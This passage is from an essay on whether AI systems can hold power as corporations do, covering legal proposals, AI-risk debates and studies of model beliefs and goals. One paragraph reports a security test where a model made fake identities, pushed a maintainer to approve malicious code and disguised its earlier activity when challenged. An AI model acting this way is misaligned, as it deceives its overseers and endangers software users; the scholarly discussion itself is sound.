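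A draft Delaware bill from June 2026 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, for a supervised trial. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court, all at an AI agent's direction. Its single member, a human or an organization, would have to give it enough capital. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to do this or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities and tell those it dealt with that it was part of a test.

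The plan has met resistance. On 26 October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The bill would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

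A law like Utah's would not obviously apply to an AIC, because the AIC is the legal person and the AI agent only manages it. Hoel and Aguirre say that this arrangement would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. Tennessee rejects AI personhood but has a statute recognising something similar, decentralized autonomous organizations, which are businesses that people govern through software. Ohio's pending bill would ban AI personhood and also stop AI systems from serving as managers or owning property.

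### What legal status proves about power

Legal status can confer power, as it did on Salomon. Without it, it is hard to own a factory or enforce a contract in one's own name. But an entity with legal status may still have no power. A river cannot decide what its guardians do, and an AIC whose agent only followed its member's instructions would be like Salomon's company, which he controlled.

An agent can also have power without being a legal person. Chesterman discusses the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let an enslaved person manage. The master owned both the fund and the slave, but some slaves used such funds to run businesses. This gave them real power over trade, although the master could take it away.

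Trade unions are another example. In 1900 a railway union supported a strike against the Taff Vale Railway in Wales. The union was not a corporation and had assumed that nobody could sue it. The next year, the House of Lords ruled that the company could sue, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. The union had been able to support a strike before any court decided that it could be sued. The ruling weakened unions, because any union could now lose its funds after a strike, and Parliament restored their protection in 1906. Arbel and colleagues hope to use legal status in the same way, by giving AI systems assets that a court can take away.

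An AI agent called Luna has been running a small shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Quinn reports that it chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees. Luna is not a legal person, and the people behind the shop can replace it, so its power may be theirs. But a job applicant whom Luna turns down still does not get the job, and a law that only denied Luna personhood would not change this. To stop AI systems from hiring people, a legislature would have to restrict what companies can let them decide.

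## The claim that corporations are already artificial intelligences

Some writers think that companies were a kind of artificial intelligence long before they had computers or let software do management work such as choosing staff. One version of this idea is Runciman's line of artificial agents, which begins with the state. Others disagree with him and with one another about how companies resemble AI, how literally to take the comparison and what follows from it.

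### Companies as machines that pursue goals

The best-known version of the idea comes from a talk that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain opened its register of companies. He argues that they are artificial, pursue goals, and replace employees, even a chief executive who damages the company, much as a body replaces its cells.

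Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that would turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. A brewery and an insurer sell different things, but both pursue revenue because they need it to survive. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to need the same means. A company usually earns revenue by selling its product, but sometimes it does better by changing the rules, through lobbying or through regulators who used to work in the industry. Rules also arrive late, as with the European Union's requirement for cookie notices, which appeared in 2011, when websites could already track people without cookies. Stross infers that the usual controls work badly on corporations and would work even worse on AI systems that change faster than the law.

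That is a reasonable warning, but the comparison with the paperclip maximizer is weaker. A maximizer has one aim, whereas Stross himself says that companies have several at once, including their product, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. His largest example is an "ecosystem" of carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers that he says kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents. This is a better example of a harmful structure than of a power holder, because the ecosystem is not an agent. No board makes decisions for all these industries, and governments and drivers contribute to the deaths too.

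List makes a more careful version of the claim, treating group agents as a special case of AI in which the hardware is social rather than electronic. If functionalists are right about the mind, circuits or a committee that votes and keeps minutes could support a belief, just as brain cells could. The logician Rohit Parikh coined the term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that run on people as a program runs on a computer. List infers that AI systems raise many of the same moral and legal questions as corporations, but not that the two are equally capable.

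If List is right that corporations are AI systems, it is easy to prove the third premise of the argument from precedent, that some AI systems have the features through which organizations hold power. Volkswagen is an AI system that has them. But the conclusion that some AI systems can hold power is then trivially true too, and it doesn't show whether a program in a data centre can. An argument about electronic systems has to show that the relevant features can exist in circuits as well as in people. Functionalism gives a reason to think that beliefs and goals can, but much less reason to think that power can, because power also depends on how everyone else responds.

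### Information processing without an agent

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see AI, markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, and deny that any of them is an agent. These technologies make a huge amount of knowledge usable by leaving most of it out. A carmaker can buy batteries without knowing how miners extract lithium, because the price gives it enough information. A tax office reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes on a form. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, call such simplified representations coarse-grainings.

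A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a coarse-grained summary of what people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants.

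*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) holds that neither language models nor older systems such as markets and bureaucracies are intelligent or can make choices. (Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their makers.) *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes at length from a 2010 essay in which Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, had already happened in the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand, but he avoided the word "purpose" as too human. Farrell concludes that people should stop worrying about a machine uprising and study how language models will change existing markets and bureaucracies.

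This is nearly the opposite of List's view. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, language models may constrain people in the way that interests Hayward, but they do not hold power. The same is plausible for markets, which never decide on a price. But a bureaucracy can decide on a pollution limit and issue it as a rule. Putting markets and bureaucracies in one category hides the difference that matters most for whether either holds power.

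In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economic historian Brad DeLong widens the category further by counting ideologies and professions as "slow-AI". He gives the Hippocratic oath and the bar exam as examples of how professions work. An oath can guide a doctor but has no goals of its own, and a definition of AI that covers everything that helps people coordinate tells us little about AI. DeLong also says that the new AI systems are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous, which is a large difference from "slow-AI".

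Part of the case against treating AI systems as agents is also out of date. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models only sample and generate text and images, and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. Developers have since used such models to build agents that plan long projects, use other software, check their own work and do original mathematics. We don't yet know whether these agents have goals of their own, but a comparison with library catalogues no longer fits what they do. The fact that a model learned from other people's writing also doesn't mean it can't be part of an agent, since most of what an educated person knows comes from other people too.

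### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the likeness between corporations and AI to explain why people in the technology industry fear AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology start-ups already behave this way: they try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore the consequences.

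Chiang argues that the strawberry picker and corporations both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's plan is a good idea. The people who run corporations may have it, but the market does not reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has imagined a monster that resembles itself. He worries much more about the market dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about that monster.

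The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the comparison but not the conclusion. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) describes corporations and future AI systems as two kinds of non-human optimizer. All of Facebook's employees know that people value offline friendships, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objects that a likeness between two things is no evidence that one of them will never exist. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because the same process drives both, but it doesn't follow that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

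He also disputes Chiang's account of where the fear came from. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. Even if the billionaires were projecting their own habits onto machines, that would not show Bostrom was wrong.

Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. That is mostly true, but Chiang also suggests that the danger from AI is unreal. He used to find it odd that an AI clever enough to solve problems no human could would never question its own plan. His own description of corporations makes this more plausible, because if a company full of thoughtful people can do harm that all of them can see, then seeing the harm is not enough to prevent it. An AI might likewise understand that people do not want a planet covered in strawberries and still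 have no reason to care.

### Work that many people can share

Corporations can do things that no individual can, which can make them seem superintelligent. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, assesses this idea using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster, and a quality superintelligence has better thoughts than any human could have. Corporations come closest to the third kind, a collective superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group.

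Yudkowsky makes the most detailed comparison, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer there could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's top chess player, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

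Simple arithmetic shows why adding people helps with some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose that one person has to do a tenth of a project in sequence, and that any number of people can share the rest equally. However many people join, they can't finish more than ten times as fast as one person. Now suppose that everyone in a group proposes a strategy and the group adopts the best one. The proposals' scores are normally distributed, with an average of 50 and about two thirds between 40 and 60.

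| People | Speed compared with one person | Average score of the best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 65 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 82 |

A thousand people come up with a strategy that one person would match less than once in a thousand attempts. But going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only seven points and hardly any speed. The table also overstates the group's ability, because its figures hold only if members think independently and can recognise the best proposal. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took one of its strongest moves for a mistake, so a committee of professionals might well have voted against it.

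AlphaGo also made Arbital's example out of date, because a company surpassed every human at Go by building a machine to play it. By late 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, had become the world's best player after only days of playing against itself. The limits Arbital describes therefore apply to a company only while its people do the thinking.

Even for companies of people, the limits are less certain than the examples suggest. Kasparov's victory does not show what a better organized chess team could do, because voting on every move is a poor way to organize one. As another example, AISafety.info says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. One reader objected that ordinary minds might together emulate a greater one if their work were organized cleverly enough. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but existing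 corporations, the supposed precedent, do not seem to have managed it. Arbital notes that their big strategic decisions are usually worse than those their cleverest employee could have made.

### Speed, redesign and divided aims

A company can get more done in a day than a person can, but it cannot think faster than its members. Its directors have to read a report before they can discuss it, and hiring more directors does not speed up the reading. This is one reason governments can regulate companies. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law can still act before a company finishes a factory that takes three years to build. An AI system could complete many rounds of planning before the directors had finished reading the report.

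Companies can also reorganize departments and train staff, but they cannot redesign the brains that do most of their thinking. Arbital adds that few companies try even the improvements open to them. Hardly any use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system, by contrast, might improve its own algorithms, or add exact copies of itself instead of hiring strangers.

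This contrast is weakening because companies now use AI systems for more of their thinking. An AI company whose models help write the code for their successors is redesigning some of its own parts. The comparison between corporations and AI works best for companies staffed only by people, which are becoming fewer each year.

The people in a company also have aims of their own, and can refuse to do things that would benefit it. If murdering a rival's chief executive would profit a company, the managers who arranged it would still risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders. Directors may also pass up lawful profits because they fear being sued personally. Arbital grants that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved like psychopaths towards the rest of the world, but even a tobacco company's staff would object to a plan that would kill them.

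Arbital compares corporations with a hypothetical AI that is vastly more intelligent than people, cooperates perfectly with its copies and wants to kill everyone who might get in its way. Existing AI systems are fast and easy to copy, but they don't have these other traits as a result. Copies that receive different instructions may work against each other, as two departments of a corporation can. The comparison shows only that an AI system could differ from a corporation in all these ways at once.

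### Whether the case for AI catastrophe proves too much

The AI researcher Katja Grace uses corporations to test a common argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. In outline, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, states it like this:

1. Any AI system that is more capable than humans will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because it is hard to specify good goals and hard to give a system exactly the goals one has specified.
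3. If most such systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering resources.

Therefore, the future will probably be very bad.

She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would want it to have. A large company also has abilities and resources far beyond any individual's. By the same reasoning, corporations should be about to ruin the future, but most people who accept the argument about AI do not believe that. So the argument seems to prove too much.

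Grace considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. She expects defenders of the argument about AI to reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. She answers that the argument then has to include the conditions that corporations fail to meet, and its defenders have to show that AI systems will meet them.

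The argument already contains part of the reply about intelligence, because its third step is about systems much more capable than people. Arbital gives good reasons to deny that corporations are this capable, except at work that many people can share. But defenders of the argument who rely on this reply have to say how much more capable than people an AI system must be for the third step to apply. A system only slightly better than the best humans might be more like a large company than a paperclip maximizer.

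AI systems might lack coherence, as corporations do. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't look for ways to manipulate everyone's brains, because nothing in their design makes them search for every possible route to profit. If AI systems turn out like this, the incoherence that makes corporations less dangerous would make AI systems less dangerous too. Whether developers will build such systems is an empirical question that can't be settled by comparing them to corporations.

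The reply that corporations consist of people is the strongest, because it distinguishes them from AI systems however intelligent those systems are. It also changes the argument, because the danger would then come from the lack of human members who could resist bad goals, as well as from great ability combined with those goals.

Someone could also reply that corporations have not destroyed us yet, but only if they think corporations will probably cause a catastrophe on the scale they fear from AI. Stross says that companies will maximize returns even if they "cook the planet".

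Arbital calls the claim that superintelligent machines are no more dangerous than corporations a "precedented therefore harmless" fallacy. The label fits someone who argues from the likeness alone. The same reasoning would imply that hydrogen bombs are safe because people have long lived with gunpowder. But Grace asks which difference between corporations and AI makes AI so much worse, without claiming that they are equally dangerous. That is a fair question even if it has a good answer.

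### Possible, survivable or more urgent

People draw three conclusions from the likeness between corporations and AI. One is that nonhumans can hold power. Corporations support this conclusion if they are group agents that hold power in their own right, but calling them artificial intelligences doesn't strengthen that support and may make the precedent look stronger than it is. Arbital points out that corporations can understand the world, plan and deceive because they consist of humans, who can do these things. Corporations therefore show that something other than a human being can hold power, but not that it can do so without human minds. If an AI system plans and deceives, its own conduct shows that it has these abilities, so the comparison with corporations isn't needed to prove it.

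Another conclusion is that humanity can survive such power, because corporations have existed for centuries and humanity is still here and much richer. But this record includes the East India Company, which conquered much of India with a private army. Many of its subjects did not survive its rule, which ended only when a more powerful organization, the British government, took over its territories in 1858.

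People have survived corporations for reasons that may not apply to every AI system. Companies act slowly enough for governments to respond. They face rivals and governments that are about as clever as they are, and the law can punish their managers personally. They also seldom stay dominant for long. Stross cites a fall in the typical lifespan of a company on the S&P 500 share index from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. The history of corporations is therefore some evidence about AI systems under similar limits, such as one that manages a single shop and that its owners can replace, but hardly any evidence about a system that acts faster than a government can or that no rival can match.

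The last conclusion drawn from the comparison is that corporations are the more urgent problem. The likeness gives this almost no support, because two similar dangers can differ greatly in how likely they are, how much harm they would do and how easily people could prevent it. Chiang may have been right in 2017 that Google's dominance of online business deserved more attention than its AI laboratory. If so, it was because of what each was doing at the time, and the laboratory's systems have since become far more capable. Arbital calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

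Farrell and colleagues also argue that talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from the problems AI already causes, such as who profits from other people's writing. This could be true even if superintelligence were a real danger. To test it, one would have to check whether governments that worry about future AI do less about present harms. They might do more, since a law that lets inspectors into AI companies can help with both.

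Chiang later gave a more defensible version of his view. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology" (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). On this version, corporations matter because they build and use AI, not because they resemble it. One of Alexander's readers similarly argued that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a dangerous AI. If so, the pressure on a company to release a model before its rivals do is a reason to worry about both the company and the model.

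## Applying the standards for organizations to AI systems

A company that builds an AI model can be powerful without the model holding any power. Whether a model can hold power depends on premise 3 of the argument from precedent, that some AI systems have the features through which organizations hold power. Theorists of group agency look for these features in a system's beliefs and goals. Some writers on AI policy look instead at how people and institutions respond to the system.

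### The parity argument

The legal scholar Migle Laukyte argues that group agents and artificial agents are alike in not being human. If they are also similar enough in the ways that matter for agency, then anyone who ascribes agency to one should ascribe it to the other. List reasons similarly, and points out that the motivating example of an agent in his book with Pettit on group agency is a robot. The argument runs:

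1. A firm is an agent because it has beliefs and goals and can act on them.
2. Anything else that meets these conditions is also an agent, whatever it consists of.
3. Some AI systems meet them.

Therefore, some AI systems are agents.

Someone who accepts this reasoning for firms cannot reject it for a machine just because the machine is made of circuits. But an objection to the agency of firms can also apply to machines. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's view that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, and that people speak of a corporation's intentions only "as if" it had them. If Velasquez is right, neither firms nor unconscious machines are agents.

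Enactivists, who ground agency in the organization of living things, have a different objection. According to Fourie, *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that language models are not agents. Its standard requires a system to set its own boundaries, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and regulate its dealings with its surroundings. A firm arguably comes closer to this than a chatbot does. It hires and dismisses its own members and has to earn money to survive, while a chatbot's developer can keep it running even if it answers badly.

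Holding power does not seem to require a struggle to survive. A foundation with an inexhaustible endowment would still have power over the people who apply to it for money. If enactivists are right that agency requires such a struggle, firms might be agents and language models might not be, but this does not seem to be a reason to think that language models cannot hold power.

The parity argument is also little help in judging how much power an agent has. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, from representing the environment to acting without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts when it detects dust has very little power, but they think even it has some claim to be an agent.

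### Whether models have beliefs

A language model may give two users opposite answers to the same question. Critics infer that its words merely fit statistical patterns, with no stable belief behind them. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training a model to predict text may give it beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical question.

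In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, the researchers asked sixteen questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. If a model has a belief about the case, one number for its confidence should be enough to predict all its answers.

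For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of a model's answers put its other answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models did much worse.

Some questions posed the same choice in different words. Suppose a bet that a patient has a disease wins two points if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so the bet is worth taking when *p* is above one third. A model should use the same threshold if it is told to order a test whenever the probability exceeds one third, or told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models showed few such inconsistencies.

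A belief can also be fragile because of what else a model believes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less secure. To measure a belief's stability, they consider each of the other statements the model does not reject, and whether the model would keep the belief if it took that statement as given. The belief's stability is the share of those statements for which it would.

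The stability estimates come from the internal activity of twelve open models. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, but only 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat. Among beliefs that a model held with similar confidence, the less stable ones usually shifted more when someone challenged them in conversation.

It is less clear which entity has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Two copies of a model can therefore start from the same information and come to believe different things, which makes it even harder to count AI systems. List attributes agency to the whole running system rather than to the computer, but this does not settle whether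 two running copies are one agent or two.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. It allows that a model's words might be about Oslo, for example, because of how the model produces them, but this would not show that the model means anything by them. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But that sceptic should be at least as doubtful about firms, because the usual evidence that firms have beliefs is that economists find it useful to model them as single decision-makers. This is less direct than Smolin and Wilder's test, which predicts a system's decisions from its other answers. The test's main limitation is that it covers only one-off decisions.

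### Whether models have goals

It is harder to show that models have goals, partly because they may not act on the preferences they state. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had twenty models choose between two tasks at a time and start on the one they chose. The more capable models less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that rules out a consistent ranking.

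The models chose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. Training does not easily explain all of this, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

Other tests give weaker support. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had thirty models choose between short-term and long-term options. Reversing the order of the options often changed the answers of several model families, especially for horizons of one to five years. Answers that change in this way reflect the order of the options rather than a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' rankings were relatively stable but the strength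 of their preferences was not. This instability mattered mainly when two options were almost equally attractive.

A goal specifies how an agent wants the world to be, so a taste for writing metaphors is also not yet a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would keep a goal under pressure. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models kept to it almost perfectly for thirty steps.

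However, when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The failures also don't clearly distinguish AI systems from firms, since a new chief executive may also continue a predecessor's bad strategy.

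A firm is an agent even though its founders choose its purpose, so an AI system can be an agent even if its goal of maximizing profit came from the researchers. Chai and Railton accept that people still set the final goals of most AI systems, which choose only the plans and intermediate goals.

Intermediate goals can also go well beyond what people had in mind. Fourie cites a security test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. To achieve its assigned goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This sequence is hard to explain without supposing that the model was trying to achieve something.

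If agency does not require life or consciousness, the most capable models are therefore about as good candidates as many firms.

### The Digital Gorilla's standard

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, set aside the question of whether AI systems have minds. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which sits wherever it wants while everyone else adjusts. They count something as an actor if it meets three conditions:

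- Other actors have to orient their behaviour around it.
- They treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues defend this standard on historical grounds. They argue, citing Dewey, that people came to treat corporations and states as actors because it was practical, not because they had concluded that these bodies had souls.

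They divide society into four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises, and those AI systems that meet the standard. A university belongs with the state or with enterprises, depending on who funds it and whom it answers to. Other technologies are only tools or channels between actors. Each kind of actor can hold five kinds of power:

| Kind of power | What its holder can do | How an AI system might use it |
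|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocate or withhold money, labour and other resources | Buying supplies without human approval |
| Epistemic | Control data and what people accept as fact | Generating data and drawing conclusions from it |
| Narrative | Shape opinion and how people interpret facts | Choosing which posts people see |
| Authoritative | Get others to comply because they accept its authority | Making decisions that people have delegated to it |
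| Physical | Use force or control movement | Operating robots |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's epistemic and narrative power is the most obvious kind of power it has so far. They exclude markets because a market results from the behaviour of many participants, has no bounded operations of its own, and cannot initiate or carry out a decision. An AI system, by contrast, has identifiable limits and produces particular outputs that people can contest.

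Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets mainly because markets lack boundaries. This is a good reason, but it in effect adds a fourth condition to the three. A carmaker has to adjust to the price of steel and cannot easily bypass it, though one could say that nobody treats the price as a decision.

The boundary between actors and markets is also hard to draw when software runs the market. A ride-hailing app that sets fares by algorithm has an operator and produces definite prices, so it may count as an actor even though it balances supply and demand as a market does.

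### Five cases

The table applies both standards to five cases. The answers for AI systems assume that agency does not require life or consciousness.

| Case | Is it an agent? | Is it an actor by the functional standard? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm such as Volkswagen | Yes, if realists about group agency are right | Yes |
| The housing market | No | No, because it is not a bounded entity |
| A credit-scoring model | No | Yes for applicants, but not for a lender that can replace it |
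| A navigation service | A very simple one at most | Hardly for drivers, but yes for people who live on its routes |
| An AI agent that shops with its user's card | Probably, if it runs on a capable model | Hardly |

A credit-scoring model turns someone's financial history into a number. The model may represent the risk that a borrower will not repay, but it has no goals and doesn't act on its own. A person who needs a mortgage still has to worry about their score for years beforehand, and they can't avoid the model if every lender uses it.

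A navigation service uses a model of the roads to look for the fastest route. We can predict its suggestions by assuming it wants to save time, so it passes a simple version of Dennett's test. Its users choose where to go and can ignore its advice. But if it sends hundreds of cars an hour down a quiet street, the residents have to put up with the traffic even if they have never used the service.

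The shopping agent is different from both because it chooses what to do next and does it. A user might tell it to keep the household supplied for €100 a week, and it would then compare prices, place orders and send back a broken kettle. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, is horrified that people give control of their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated. Even so, the user can cancel the card and a shop can refuse the order. The agent can lose its user a lot of money, but few other people have to pay attention to it.

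The two standards therefore conflict in both cases. The credit-scoring model affects people's lives but is not an agent, while the shopping agent probably is one but affects few people. Neither case shows that an AI system holds significant power in its own right. On Lukes's view, only an agent can hold power, so the credit-scoring model belongs with tools and structures. The shopping agent can hold power, but so far it has little.

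That could change if millions of households used the same shopping agent. Sellers would have to design their products and web pages with it in mind, and those it never chose might go out of business. It would then meet the functional standard too. If its copies shared the same preferences and sellers correctly anticipated them, it might also have elicitory power.

### Scorecards and traffic lights

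The functional standard may be too broad, because it could include traffic lights. Drivers have to organize their journeys around traffic lights, they treat a red light as an instruction to stop, and they cannot lawfully bypass it. Traffic lights also have clear boundaries and definite outputs, so the reason for excluding markets does not apply to them.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give a partial answer by distinguishing ordinary software, which carries out instructions fixed in advance, from AI systems, which make classifications and predictions that replace human judgment. People who rely on an AI system, unlike those who rely on a rulebook or a timed traffic light, hand over discretion and not just processing.

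But this answer does not fit credit scoring, which is one of their own examples. A lender might give applicants 40 points for a steady job, 30 for never missing a payment and 20 for owning a home, and approve anyone with at least 60. The applicant is in the same position whether a clerk adds up the points on paper or a computer does. By the three conditions, both the paper scorecard and the computer are actors, or neither is. If discretion is what matters, neither is, and applying the standard requires looking inside the system after all.

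They count being embedded in infrastructure among the qualities that make an AI system an actor, because organizations redesign their work around the system and then struggle to remove it. The same is true of a railway gauge, which nobody thinks is an actor. They do not explain why being hard to remove should count towards being an actor for software but not for a railway gauge.

### The firm behind the system

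Someone applying the functional standard may also attribute a firm's power to the system it uses. When a bank's fraud software freezes an account, the customer can't override the software, but the bank can. A lender that tells a rejected applicant "the computer decided" encourages the applicant to treat the software as an actor. If the applicant does so, that would count under the standard as evidence that the computer did decide.

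In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The court attributed that decision to Schufa rather than to its software.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They come closest when they say that an AI system's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", coming from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on the system. They also list ways for companies to restrain an AI system, such as owning it, controlling its training data and limiting its capabilities. But legitimacy is different from power. A pollution agency gets all its authority from the legislature, yet it can still have power of its own when the two chambers disagree.

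Their examples of failed systems mostly support the objection. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's". In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. Ministers could bypass the algorithm even though students could not. The condition that others cannot easily bypass a system therefore needs to specify who the others are. If they include the organization that runs the system, neither Amazon's tool nor the grading algorithm meets the condition.

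List's account of control is a better way to separate a system's power from its owner's. For List, an agent controls an action if its own intentions make the difference to whether the action happens. As with the health ministry's system, the test is to change only the system's goals and see whether the action changes. The test does not apply to the credit-scoring model, which has no goals. If the lender approves more applicants by lowering its threshold, the lender has made the difference.

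The shopping agent is a mixed case. Suppose its user asks for printer paper and doesn't care about the brand. If the agent would have bought a different brand had its preferences been different, its preferences determine which manufacturer gets the money. The user still has the power to decide whether to buy paper, but the agent chooses the manufacturer, unless its developer trained it to favour one.

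## Organizations need people's cooperation and AI systems may not

The shopping agent can choose a brand of printer paper and order it by itself. Volkswagen can do this only if somebody who works there places the order or sets up software to place it. List explains the difference by distinguishing constitution from causation. People constitute a group agent, meaning that it consists of them and the way they work together. They usually only cause an AI system, by designing it and putting it into operation. A drone with a remote human pilot is a hybrid. List thinks an AI system could even evolve in an artificial environment, with no human designer or operator.

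### Human parts and human causes

This distinction makes it harder to use one argument that AI systems hold no power of their own. A reductionist who thinks that Volkswagen's power is only its members' power cannot say the same of an AI system, which has no members. The reductionist can still say that the system's power belongs to its developer, owner or user, but has to show that they control what it does. Having built the system is not enough, just as a shipyard does not share a navy's power because it built the ships.

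But the distinction also weakens the argument from precedent, because a company gets its ability to plan from people who can already plan. A single human being is a better precedent for AI on this point, because neurons have no beliefs or plans of their own. Enactivists would reject this precedent too, because neurons are alive and the components of an AI system are not.

How far people can restrain a power holder depends less on whether they are parts of it than on how badly it needs them and how easily it could replace them. A king's cooks are not parts of the king, but he will go hungry if they all refuse to cook. An AI system needs technicians and the people who run chip factories and power stations, and they could stop it without being parts of it. An organization's members are parts of it, but their hold over it also depends on how much it needs them and how easily it could find substitutes.

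### How members hold an organization back

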